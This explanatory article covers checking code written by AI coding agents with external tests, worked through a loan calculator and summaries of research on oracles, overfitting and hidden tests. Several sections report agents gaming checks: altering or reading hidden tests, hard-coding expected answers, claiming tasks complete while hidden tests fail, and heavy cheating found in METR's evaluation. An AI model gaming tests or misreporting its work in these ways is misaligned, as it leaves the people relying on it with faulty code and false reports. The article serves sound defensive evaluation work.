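# Checking code written by AI agents with external tests instead of reading it

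## Accepting code by what it does

In acceptance testing, the person or organisation that commissioned a piece of software (the principal) decides whether to accept it by running it on some inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. This does not involve reading the source code, which many buyers would be unable to do.

Coding agents are a newer source of code. They are AI systems that write, run and revise code over many steps without a person directing each one. When an agent finishes, whoever assigned the work must accept or reject an implementation (the source code, as distinct from what the program does when it runs) that is often longer than anyone intends to read.

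### How much code people still read

Software companies usually guard against bad code through code review, in which a programmer submits a change as a pull request and a colleague reads it before it joins the main codebase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures how this process changed at one mid-sized business-software company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers a goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. By April 2026 they had roughly met it, and the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI in its own labels.

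Total volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. The changes also got longer, from a median of 35 lines to 61. As the load grew, human review declined, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment held steady at around half. The share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to about 84%.

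Coarse indicators of software quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because such indicators miss unnoticed defects, outages and code that has become hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable site, with no cap on spending for AI tools, so the pressure on reviewers may well be milder elsewhere. Still, nearly a third of the changes at the company are now merged without any human review.

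Those changes are a few dozen lines long, but some deliveries are much larger. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, that added over a million lines. Some teams also forbid human review. *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) quotes the rule of one such team, at the software company StrongDM: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

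### A loan calculator

A small example makes the rest easier to follow. Suppose a lender asks a coding agent for a loan calculator with a web page. A visitor types in the amount, the annual interest rate and the number of months, and the page shows the monthly payment. The lender gives the agent the standard formula:

M = P·r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here M is the monthly payment, P the amount borrowed, r the monthly interest rate as a fraction and n the number of payments. The formula follows from the requirement that the payments, each discounted back to the day of the loan at the rate r, add up to P.

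P = M/(1 + r) + M/(1 + r)² + … + M/(1 + r)ⁿ

Summing that series and solving for M gives the formula. For 200,000 at 6% a year over 360 months, r is 0.06/12 = 0.005. The top of the fraction is 1,000 and the bottom is about 0.83396, so the payment is 1,199.10 a month.

The agent returns a folder of code for the arithmetic, the form, the layout and the error messages. The lender has three main ways to check the code without reading it. A fixed-value test runs the calculator on a loan of 200,000 at 6% over 360 months and compares the output with 1,199.10, a figure someone wrote down beforehand. A differential comparison runs a few thousand loans through both the new calculator and a reference system, such as the one the lender's branches already use, and examines every difference. An end-to-end browser test uses a script to open the page in a real browser, type the three numbers into the form,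 press the button and check the payment on the screen.

### Tests and oracles

All three have the same structure. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines testing as stimulating a system and observing its response, so a usable test needs at least one stimulus followed by at least one observation. Both terms are broad. A stimulus can be a number in a form, a configuration setting or the contents of a database. An observation can be the payment on the screen or the time the page took to show it. The language setting of the visitor's browser is also a stimulus, and if it is German, 1.199,10 may be the correct response.

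A test needs an oracle, which is whatever determines whether an output is correct. The oracle can be a written-down value, a reference system, a rule or a human judge. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes the two most familiar forms, the expected result itself and a reference program that generates expected results.

Formally, Barr and colleagues treat an oracle as a partial function from sequences of stimuli and observations to true or false, which means it need not have an answer for every sequence. The figure 1,199.10 is an oracle for only one loan. The formula covers many more, but at an interest rate of zero it becomes 0/0 and gives no answer, even though 200,000 repaid over 360 months without interest is clearly 555.56 a month. A partial oracle is often enough. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) requires only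 that an oracle determine, for each test and each version of the program, whether that test should have passed.

A specification states what the program should do, and it is the most obvious source of an oracle. Ideally it is written in mathematical logic, but the lender's is more likely to be a formula plus a paragraph of English. Even with a precise specification, somebody has to decide that the formula's result and the page's are the same answer, because the formula yields 1199.10105 and further digits, while the page shows a currency sign, a comma and two decimals.

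That decision can go wrong in two opposite ways. The tests can accept a faulty program, which is a false pass, or reject a correct one, which is a false alarm. A test that requires exactly 1,199.10 raises a false alarm if the specification never mentioned rounding and the calculator correctly returns the unrounded figure. A test that accepts anything within 25 of the expected value gives a false pass to 1,178.74, which is wrong under the lender's formula but is what the calculator returns if the agent reads 6% as an effective annual rate (one that already includes the compounding) and converts it to a monthly rate accordingly.

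Barr and colleagues make this exact with an imaginary oracle G, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer. For a real oracle D and any observed behaviour a:

- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that whatever it accepts really is correct.
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it accepts everything that is correct.

An unsound oracle passes some incorrect code, and an incomplete one rejects some correct code. Oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete, and in practice people tune them towards the less harmful mistake.

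These definitions concern one observed behaviour at a time, but a principal accepts or refuses a whole program. A set of tests can therefore produce a false pass even when every oracle in it is perfect. If the agent's calculator ignores the months field and always computes with 360, it will still be right to the cent on every thirty-year loan. But a customer who enters a fifteen-year loan of 200,000 will see a payment of 1,199.10 when the true payment is 1,687.71. The program passes if the tests include only thirty-year loans.

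### The oracle problem

The loan calculator is easy to test because the right answer is in any finance textbook. Often the right answer isn't recorded anywhere. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable" programs, ones "written in order to determine the answer in the first place", so there is no known answer to compare their output with. Suppose the lender also asks for an estimate of how many of next year's borrowers will fall behind on their payments. The agent can deliver a page that shows 4.2%, but the lender has nothing to check that number against. The difficulty of finding a source of right answers is called the oracle problem.

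Checking outputs has proved harder than choosing inputs, the other half of testing. Barr and colleagues point out that nearly four decades of research on generating test inputs automatically had produced many significant advances, but none that helped check whether the outputs were right. A few lines of code can generate ten thousand loans, but working out the correct payment for each one is harder.

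Their survey sorts 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle comes from. The largest group, 317, relies on a formal specification, which most projects don't have and which tends to go out of date. Another 245 derive an oracle from another available source: an earlier version of the program, a second program written independently by another team, the documentation, or a relation that must hold between outputs. For example, the lender can check that borrowing twice as much on the same terms doubles the payment, give or take a cent for rounding, without knowing the correct payment for any loan.

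A smaller group of 76 uses implicit oracles, which need no knowledge of the subject because they look for behaviour that is wrong in nearly any program, such as a crash. They take little effort and apply widely, but they cannot detect a wrong number in the output, so they would accept either 1,199.10 or 1,178.74.

The remaining 56 deal with cases where there is no automatic oracle, so a person has to judge the output. Writing down the expected results and evaluating what the program did both take a lot of work. Machine-generated inputs make the job harder. A loan officer would notice a badly wrong payment on a loan of 200,000 over thirty years, but hardly anyone would notice one on 183,411.07 at 5.913% over 287 months, so someone has to recalculate each such payment.

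Language models have since made oracles as well as inputs easy to write, and this has shifted attention to where an oracle's authority comes from. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a systematic review, classifies oracles separately by their form, how they compute pass or fail, and the source of their authority. None of the 14 earlier reviews it examined had organised the subject by source of authority.

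A principal who won't read the code needs to know a test's authority, that is, where its expected result came from. A test that expects 1,199.10 looks the same whether the figure came from the lender's books or from someone running the agent's calculator and copying the output. In the second case, the test can detect later changes to the program, but it is no evidence that the program was right to begin with. An external test's expected result is set by someone or something other than the agent that wrote the code. Willison raises the same worry when he asks how anyone can prove that software works if coding agents write both the implementation and the tests.

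### What a green result covers

Testing tools usually report success in green. People tend to read that one colour as the answer to three separate questions.

A green result generally means that no test failed, which can be true even if some tests never ran. For example, if the machine that runs the lender's tests has no browser installed, the tool may skip every browser test and still report success, even though nobody has opened the page. Before merging the Bun port, Sumner checked by hand that the tests were running and not being skipped. His chart of test runs uses one shade of green for runs in which everything passed and a dimmer one for runs that had no failures but stopped early. A principal can do something similar by comparing the number of tests that ran with the number that exist.

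Tests show directly whether the program passed, but only for the inputs they used and by the standard of their oracles. Fifty passing tests mean that an oracle accepted the program's behavior fifty times. The calculator that always assumes 360 months can easily pass fifty tests.

A program can pass every test and still not do what was wanted, because the specification itself can be wrong. Suppose the lender advertises 6% as an effective annual rate, but whoever wrote the request copied the formula and divided the rate by twelve. The agent implements the formula faithfully, and the tests all pass because they come from the same request. Every customer with the standard loan then sees a monthly payment of 1,199.10, when under the lender's own terms it should be 1,178.74.

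People may also disagree about what the code should do. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* notes that one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's, then assumes agreement so that it can focus on its own subject. The lender cannot assume agreement as easily. If the accounts department wants payments to the cent and the sales team wants whole numbers on the page, someone has to choose before a test can use 1,199.10 as the expected result.

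## Who writes the tests and what the agent can see of them

Suppose the lender adds a sentence to its request: "Add an arrangement fee of 1% to the amount borrowed." A customer who borrows 200,000 should now repay 202,000 plus interest, so the monthly payment at 6% over 360 months should rise from 1,199.10 to 1,211.09. The agent misreads the sentence and leaves the loan at 200,000. It divides the 2,000 fee evenly over the 360 months, which adds 5.56 to each payment and makes it 1,204.66. The agent then writes a test that checks for 1,204.66, based on the same misreading, so the test passes.

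More tests from the same agent won't help. It could write five hundred tests covering every amount and term the lender offers, and all of them would pass. One test from the lender's accounts department that expects a monthly payment of 1,211.09 would fail. Without that test, the lender would undercharge each customer with this loan by 6.43 a month, or about 2,300 over the life of the loan.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) describes a similar case. Four coding agents worked on small web applications, each with a three-step task and hidden tests that Dhuri had written beforehand from the task text. In one condition the agents also received a page of general coding rules. One rule was to add idempotency keys (labels that let a server recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice). Another was to do exactly what the task specified, which did not include adding keys.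 Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, followed the rule about keys. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules page, it reported the task complete with all tests passing, but its code passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. The agent's own tests did pass, so its report was accurate about those.

Codex CLI scored 99.0% on the hidden tests without the rules page and 67.7% with it. The other three agents followed the task, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points. The 11 steps come from only four applications, and each combination ran once, so there is too little data to estimate how often an agent goes wrong in this way.

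### Possible authors

The principal is the natural person to write the tests, because they know what the software is for. The lender's accounts department can take twenty payments from its books for the tests, or work them out by hand, and nobody is better placed to say what the fee means. But writing tests takes staff time, and people tend to test the cases they already have in mind.

A lender with no staff free to write the tests can hire a third party, such as an accountant or a testing firm. The third party has not seen how the agent interpreted the request and has no reason to interpret it the same way. But both work from the same request, so a badly worded sentence about the fee could mislead them in the same way.

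For some software, a standards body has already published a conformance suite (a set of tests meant to be run against any implementation of the same standard). Such a suite is written independently of both the agent and the principal, but it covers only what the standard covers. A suite for interest calculations might test how leap years are handled, but it would not test this lender's 1% fee.

A second AI model is much cheaper than any of these. The lender can give it the written request, withhold the code and ask for a full set of tests. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured how good such tests are. The researchers prepared detailed specifications for 165 open-source command-line programs and made an average of 74 faulty copies of each program, with each copy breaking a single requirement. An agent that saw only the specification wrote a test suite.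 The researchers then ran the suite on the correct program, which it should accept, and on the faulty copies, which it should reject. Separately, the same agents wrote programs from the same specifications, and the researchers ran the reference tests on those.

| Model | Share of its tests that accept the correct program | Share of faulty copies its tests caught | Share of reference tests its own program passed |
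|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

The better models evidently understood the specifications, since they rarely wrote a wrong test and their own programs were mostly right. Yet their tests missed about half of the faults or more. Some suites were too small. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about a fifth as many tests as the reference suites contain. Other suites covered the main function but left out combinations of inputs. For example, one specification required a search command to accept several files, and a faulty version of the command ignored every file after the first. Claude Opus 5 caught the fault by testing the command with two files, while GPT-5.6 Sol missed it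 because it only tested with one.

A test with a well-chosen input can still miss a bug if its check on the output is too weak. The same search program could also write a script for whichever command shell the user named, and another faulty copy wrote one for a different shell. Claude Opus 5 tested that request but checked only that the script was long and mentioned the right commands, and the wrong script met both conditions.

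Combining tests from several models helps only a little. Claude Opus 5's tests caught 54% of the faulty copies, and adding those written by GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised the total to 59%. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a working copy of the program to experiment with raised its score only from 37.7% to 38.1%, which suggests that the difficulty is in choosing what to test.

Ordinary projects may well do worse than these figures. Egashira and colleagues wrote unusually full specifications, and when they replaced these with the developers' own documentation for 30 of the programs, the share of faults that GPT-5.6 Sol caught fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. The faults were also artificial, and real ones may be easier or harder to catch. A lender who has a second model write the tests has to look into each failure, because at 96.1% validity, a suite of a hundred tests will raise about four false alarms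 on a correct calculator.

Tests written by models compare better with tests from other sources when the problem is short and precisely stated. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) used 41 recent problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and AI-written solutions that had passed all of the public sample tests. Tests from a Claude agent exposed more of the faulty solutions than tests from five other sources, including randomly generated inputs, at every limit the researchers set on the number of inputs.

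Keeping the code hidden from the second model matters a good deal. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 291 tasks from 13 Python projects. Each agent received a written requirement, the surrounding project and an implementation, and was told to take the requirement as the standard. Its checks had to reject a version that violated the requirement, and accept both the correct version and others that differed from it only where the requirement left a choice. No agent managed this on more than 63% of tasks. The agents missed the violation on 18% to 35% of tasks, and rejected code that the requirement allowed on 15% to 27%. For the loan calculator, an example of the second mistake would be a test that requires an error message to have exact wording when the lender asked only for an error.

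On 100 of the tasks, the researchers then showed the agents the faulty version as the example implementation. The share of tasks with fully correct checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 caught the violation on 33% of these tasks, down from 66%. When its checks rejected the code it was shown, it usually concluded that the checks were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to conclude that the code was wrong and still caught most violations, but its checks rejected the correct version, which it had not seen, on 29% of tasks, up from 4%. The violations were hard to catch, chosen because the projects' own tests had missed them, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to ordinary work. The drop is still a good reason not to show the agent's calculator to whoever writes the lender's tests. A model that has seen the code return 1,204.66 may well write that down as the expected result.

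The coding agent can also draft the tests itself and have the principal approve each one, as in TiCoder, a research system that asks users to accept or reject small tests of what they meant. The agent would ask the lender whether a loan of 200,000 at 6% over 360 months, with the fee, should cost 1,204.66 a month. If someone in accounts works out the figure and answers no, the lender catches the agent's misreading before it does any damage. A figure the lender has checked carries the lender's authority, even though the agent typed it. But a busy manager who clicks "approve" without anyone doing the calculation adds nothing. The lender also sees only the cases the agent thought to ask about, so if the agent has forgotten that loans can run for fifteen years, it won't propose a test with a fifteen-year loan.

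### Test overfitting

An agent working against tests runs them, changes the code when one fails, and repeats this until they all pass. Sometimes the final code passes those tests but fails others for the same requirement, which is called test overfitting. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because the tests cover only part of the requirement.

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured how often code that passes a model's own tests fails the developers' tests. They used 449 bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. For each one, a language model wrote a patch (a change to the code) and a test, working from the report and the existing code. The researchers then ran the developers' tests, which included hidden ones written for that issue and older ones that check existing behaviour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced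 229 patches that passed its own tests, and 50 of those (21.8%) failed the developers' tests. GPT-4o produced 176 patches that passed its own tests, and 58 of those (33.0%) failed the developers' tests.

The models then revised the patches that had failed the generated tests, with up to 15 rounds of feedback. Claude 3.7 Sonnet started with 220 such patches and got 22 of them to pass. Of those 22, 14 still failed the developers' tests, which raised Claude's overall overfitting rate to 25.5%. GPT-4o's rate rose to 35.9%. Claude's other eight patches passed the developers' tests, but one had already passed them before the revision and two other issues went from solved to unsolved, so Claude solved a net five more issues.

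In one issue, for example, the administration pages of Django, a framework for building websites, displayed a type of structured data in the wrong format. The bug report gave a single example, and the generated test also checked only one. The revised code handled that example correctly, but it displayed a blank placeholder for data that could not be converted to the right format. The developers' test required the code to display such data in its original form.

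When the researchers gave the models the developers' hidden tests, the share of passing patches that broke something else fell to 5.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11.3% for GPT-4o. Better tests therefore help a great deal, but some patches still caused damage that only the older tests revealed. The study counts a patch as overfitted whether the patch or the tests were weak.

Both models are now old (GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025), but newer measurements on different tasks do not suggest that the problem has gone away. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents create or improve other AI agents, using a few visible cases during development and held-out cases, which the coding agents could not read while they worked, for the final score. In eleven of the runs that created a new agent, that agent scored at least 90 at the end of development, but these eleven agents averaged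 9.9 on the held-out cases. One of them had its two development cases written directly into the code. Of the 33 runs that edited an existing agent and delivered a result, 13 had fitted the agent to the visible cases. Fragile code could also have lowered the held-out scores. Of 270 held-out executions that the researchers traced in the creation tasks, 58.1% failed a basic validity check, nearly all because the program crashed or ran out of time.

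A gap between visible and held-out scores can therefore have causes other than fitting to the visible cases. *OWE-Bench* (2026) lists several, including harder hidden cases, different scoring and random variation between runs. To account for them, it compares the agents' gap with the gap for a good solution that nobody fitted to the visible cases. On a task about designing multistorey buildings, the agents' gap was larger than that of the best-known designs by 0.107 on the task's reward scale (95% interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of that excess was associated with building size, which counted for more in the hidden set. The lender could make the same comparison using its old branch calculator. If that calculator also does worse on the held-out loans, those loans are probably harder, or some of their expected values are wrong.

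### What the agent can read and change

Once the lender has a good set of tests from its accounts department, it has to decide where to keep them. The least restrictive option, common in ordinary software work, is to put them in the project folder, where the agent can read and edit them like any other file. The agent can then fit its code to the 1,211.09 in the test or change the test.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents take such shortcuts. They altered the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. In some tasks they changed one expected value, as if a misprint made the lender's test expect 1,121.09. In others they added a second test that contradicted the first. An honest agent can't pass, so every pass counts as cheating. The instructions told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they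 found one that was wrong.

On 349 tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the versions with one changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 50% of the contradictory versions, and o3, an older OpenAI model, passed 49%. Rates were far lower on small single-file problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the versions with one changed value. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly altered the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of shortcuts, including writing the answers to specific test cases into the code.

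The wording of the instruction made a large difference on the small problems. When the tests were contradictory, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the problems under a loose instruction to implement the function and pass all tests, but on 1% under a strict instruction to stop and explain. The strict wording reduced cheating much less on the larger projects, and the 54% above was measured with it.

These rates come from impossible tasks, so the lender can't use them to estimate how often an agent would cheat when honest work can succeed. They do show what may happen when one of the lender's own tests is wrong, which is quite likely in a suite of any size. The models are also from 2025, and newer ones have not obviously stopped cheating. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it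 had evaluated in the same set-up.

METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, which is METR's usual rule, and over 270 hours if it counted as success. R&D World reports a third estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, when METR excluded the cheating attempts. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The estimates differ entirely because of how the scorer treats passes the model got by cheating. A principal who looks only at whether the tests passed in the end is in effect counting those passes as successes.

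Making the tests read-only stops an agent from passing by altering them. The lender can lock the files, or restore the original copies before the run that counts. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, agents with read-only tests did about as well on ordinary, solvable tasks as agents with full access. The restriction worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, whose main shortcut was to alter the tests. But an agent can still read every expected value and write code that returns it.

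An agent can also pass a test it hasn't altered without doing what was asked. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes a bug in Django's handling of output. Programs often hold text back and send it in batches, and a "flush" command sends all the held text at once. Django's flush command had no effect on the real output, and the task was to fix that. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small model, made the program flush after every piece of text it wrote but left the command itself broken. The project's test wrote some text, gave the command, wrote more text and then checked whether a flush had happened at any point, so the patch passed. It failed Gao's own test, which cleared the record of flushes just before giving the command. The patch also caused crashes with outputs that could accept text but had no flush function, which had worked until then. Devstral, another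 small model, fixed the bug properly and also passed the project's test.

A stricter arrangement is to hide the tests from the agent and tell it only whether its latest version passed. The agent then has no expected values to copy and no test files to edit. When Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini hid the tests, the cheating rate fell to nearly zero. They think most of the remaining passes came from code that happened to be flexible enough to handle the altered tests.

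Even a bare pass or fail gives an agent some information about hidden tests. Ahmed and colleagues tried this arrangement too, hiding the generated tests during revision and reporting only whether the code passed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet revised 14 patches until they passed, but 8 of them failed the developers' tests. With GPT-4o, 11 of 16 failed. The models could not see the tests, but they could keep changing the code after each fail until it passed. Each resubmission also gives a faulty program another chance to pass by luck. A report that also names the loan that failed and the payment it should have shown reveals the test itself.

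The strictest arrangement is to run the held-out tests once, after the agent has finished. The agent gets no feedback from them, so it can only try to meet the requirement in general. This makes the result the easiest of the four to interpret, but the tests lose some of their value as soon as the lender uses them. If the calculator fails and the lender explains why, the agent will fix it for exactly those loans, so the next check should use new ones. The accounts department can easily pick different loan amounts and terms, but a test that took someone a week to design is harder to replace.

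All of this assumes that the agent cannot reach the hidden tests. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search records of 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks for shortcuts that had affected the score. One task asked for a fix to Ansible, a tool for managing servers. The finished fix and the supposedly hidden tests were both in the agent's workspace. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, found them, ran the tests and submitted a patch identical to the official one, receiving full credit without having solved the problem.

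It is hard to say how often agents read hidden tests, partly because several of the benchmarks contributed only runs that already looked suspicious. One of these was the benchmark with the Ansible task, where 14 of 130 runs showed some shortcut. In two sets without that selection, 9 of 104 and 5 of 111 runs did, and five sets had none. These counts include shortcuts other than reading hidden tests. The method also misses some cases, and found only 29 of 38 in one hand-checked sample.

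Shao and colleagues recommend running hidden tests in a separate environment that the agent cannot read, and StrongDM keeps its test scenarios outside the codebase. A principal can also check afterwards whether the agent tried to read the hidden tests. Dhuri searched the records of all 807 steps for mentions of the hidden files and found six, none of which was a real attempt to read them.

### What hiding the tests costs

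An agent does worse honest work when it can't see the tests, because it has less information. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests lowered scores on the ordinary tasks as well as on the impossible ones. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested a milder case, in which agents handled a series of requests on the same project and never saw the tests for the current request. Letting them see the tests for earlier requests raised results by 4 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.

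The old tests raised scores in two ways. They showed an agent when a new change had broken something that used to work, which is help any principal would want to give. They also revealed names and conventions that the next set of hidden tests relied on, so an agent without the old tests could write good code and still fail because it had chosen a different name for something.

The main way a hidden test can be unfair is by checking for something the request doesn't specify. Suppose the lender always rounds payments up to the next cent, so that the final payment is never larger than the others, but the request never mentions rounding. Without the fee, the formula gives 1,199.10105 for the standard loan, and the lender's hidden test expects 1,199.11. An agent that rounds in the usual way gets 1,199.10 and fails, and it can't tell from the pass/fail report whether the fee, the formula or the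 rounding is wrong. If the test were visible, the agent would see the convention immediately.

Whoever writes the tests may also settle a question that the request leaves open. The rules page in Dhuri's study required agents both to add idempotency keys and to do exactly what the task asked, and the hidden tests followed Dhuri's own reading of that conflict. A principal who wanted the keys would have written different tests, and Codex CLI might have done better than the other three on them.

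An agent also can't point out a mistake in a test it can't see, which agents sometimes do when they have a way to. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini gave agents the option of stopping and flagging a task for a human when they found an error in it. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. When tests are hidden, the principal has to investigate whether the code or the test is wrong after each failure, since even widely used coding benchmarks have contained wrong tests.

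The lender can avoid most of these problems by hiding the test cases but not the rules. It can state the fee, the rounding and the treatment of a zero interest rate in the request, provide ten worked loans as examples, and hold back a few hundred others that follow the same rules. The agent can then build its own tests for the cases it hasn't been shown, though it may need to be told to. OWE-Bench examined failed attempts on seven tasks where visible scores had been a poor guide, and in five of them the main failure was that the agent never tried its work on cases like the hidden ones. Before using a held-out test, the lender should check that the expected result follows from a specific sentence in the request, and add one if it doesn't.

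## Fixed-value tests

In a fixed-value test of the loan calculator, a script enters one loan, compares the calculated payment with the figure someone recorded beforehand, and reports a pass or a fail. A useful failure report includes the input, the expected value and the actual value, because "test 14 failed" is little help in finding the fault.

Testers usually keep such cases as rows in a file and have one script run them all. Adding a test then means adding a row, which someone in the accounts department can do without knowing how to program. Leaving out the arrangement fee, a first file for the calculator might hold these four rows:

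| Amount | Annual rate | Months | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 6% | 360 | 1,199.10 |
| 200,000 | 0% | 360 | 555.56 |
| 200,000 | 6% | 1 | 201,000.00 |
| 200,000 | 6% | −360 | an error message and no payment |

The standard loan checks the formula. The formula gives no answer at zero interest, so the agent has to write separate code for that case. Without that code, the program may crash or show the customer "NaN", which many programming languages produce when a calculation has no numerical answer. The zero-interest row also catches a calculator that cuts off extra decimals instead of rounding. The exact answer is 555.5555…, so that calculator shows 555.55 instead of 555.56. The standard loan doesn't catch this error, because 1,199.10105 becomes 1,199.10 either way.

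The payment on the one-month loan is easy to work out without the formula. After a month, the borrower repays the loan plus one month's interest, which is 200,000 × 1.005 = 201,000.00. If the agent wrongly assumed that payments fall at the start of each month, the calculator would return 200,000.00, which includes no interest. The same mistake on the standard loan gives 1,193.14, which looks plausible.

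A term of −360 months makes no sense, but the formula still returns −199.10. The program should reject this input, so the test should check that it shows an error message and no payment.

### Where the expected values come from

Someone in accounts can calculate the expected values by hand. This is slow, but it doesn't depend on any existing program. People make mistakes, though, and rounding too early is enough to make a value wrong. The denominator for the standard loan is about 0.83396, and a person who rounds it to 0.834 gets a payment of 1,199.04. A correct calculator would then fail the test by six cents. Having two people do the calculation separately catches most mistakes.

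Published tables save the work, but they use their own rounding and conventions. A table that lists the payment per 1,000 borrowed to two decimals gives 6.00 for a thirty-year loan at 6%, which makes the payment on the standard loan 1,200.00. A table for Canadian fixed-rate mortgages, which usually compound twice a year, gives 1,189.65. Although both figures are correct for their purpose, neither is the right expected value here.

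Organisations that set standards, such as those for encryption methods and file formats, often publish test vectors, which are inputs paired with the exact outputs the standard requires. Many programmers have usually run these vectors already, so mistakes in them tend to have been found. Like conformance suites, test vectors cover only what the standard covers.

The easiest source of expected values is an old system. The lender can run ten thousand past loans through its branch calculator and save the payments. These record what the old program did, which may not be correct. If the branch calculator cuts off extra decimals, the expected payment for the interest-free loan will be 555.55. A correct new calculator will fail that test, and an agent told to make all tests pass will probably copy the old bug. The lender might want to keep the old behavior if existing contracts contain the old figures,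 but someone should make that decision knowingly.

Expected values can also reflect the limits of the old version. Sumner describes a test from the Bun port that fed the program a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error. The old version would run out of a certain kind of memory, so a clean error was the best it could do. The new version used less of that memory, so it read the whole file and failed the test.

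### Boundaries and tolerances

The zero rate and the one-month term are boundaries, meaning inputs at the edge of the permitted range or at a point where the program must start behaving differently. They deserve tests because it is easy to get them wrong by one. If the lender offers terms from 1 to 360 months, the useful terms to test are 0 and 361, which the calculator should refuse, and 1 and 360, which it should accept. If the agent wrote "less than 360" where it needed "at most 360", the calculator would refuse every thirty-year loan, but tests at 100, 200 and 300 months would still pass.

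A principal can find some boundaries by reading the request, but others exist only inside the code. According to the release notes for Bun 1.4.1, version 1.4.0 introduced a fault that made web requests time out too early if the programmer had set a time limit of four seconds or less. An outsider would have no reason to think four seconds was special. Someone who doesn't read the code can only come across such a boundary by testing many ordinary values as well as the obvious edges.

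Round numbers are poor choices for a test's ordinary values because they can hide rounding errors. At 6% a year the monthly rate is exactly 0.005, so a calculator that wrongly rounds the monthly rate to four decimal places still shows the correct payment for the standard loan. At 5.9% the monthly rate is 0.0049166…, and the same calculator shows a payment of 1,183.71 instead of 1,186.27.

The tester also has to set a tolerance, which is how far a result may differ from the expected value. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so two correct programs can give slightly different results. A test that requires unrounded numbers to match exactly will therefore fail some correct programs. The tolerance has to be larger than any difference the request allows and smaller than the effect of the smallest fault worth catching.

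If the request specifies rounding to the nearest cent, only 1,199.10 is correct, and the tolerance on the displayed payment should be zero. If it doesn't mention rounding, the test can accept anything within a cent of the unrounded value. The test will then also accept 555.55 for the interest-free loan, which is another reason to specify the rounding rule in the request.

A tolerance set as a percentage can be too wide. For example, 1% of the standard payment is about 12, which is enough to accept the 1,193.14 from the calculator with its payments at the start of the month. Faults are also harder to detect on small loans. On a loan of 1,000 over the same term, that mistake changes the payment only from 6.00 to 5.97, so a tolerance of five cents would miss it there but catch it on a loan of 200,000.

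### Passing with a list of answers

All four tests in the lender's file would pass on a program that cannot calculate anything:

```
200000, 6%, 360   ->  show 1199.10
200000, 0%, 360   ->  show 555.56
200000, 6%, 1     ->  show 201000.00
anything else     ->  show an error
```

This program is a lookup table, and making the test file longer doesn't rule that out, because a table with ten thousand entries can pass ten thousand tests. Trying one loan that isn't in the file is usually enough to expose it. For example, the monthly payment on a loan of 200,000 at 6% over 180 months should be 1,687.71, but this program shows an error.

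An agent is more likely to write a real formula for most loans and add a few special lines for the tested loans that the formula gets wrong. New inputs expose this too, if they include similar loans. For example, if a special line covers an interest-free loan of 200,000, the lender can test one of 150,000 over the same term, which should cost 416.67 a month.

### Conformance suites

Conformance suites, which provide ready-made fixed-value tests for a public standard, are much older than coding agents. Willison's posts about them go back to 2003, and one from 2010 describes how Twitter published a file of test cases for anyone writing a program that extracts links and usernames from tweets.

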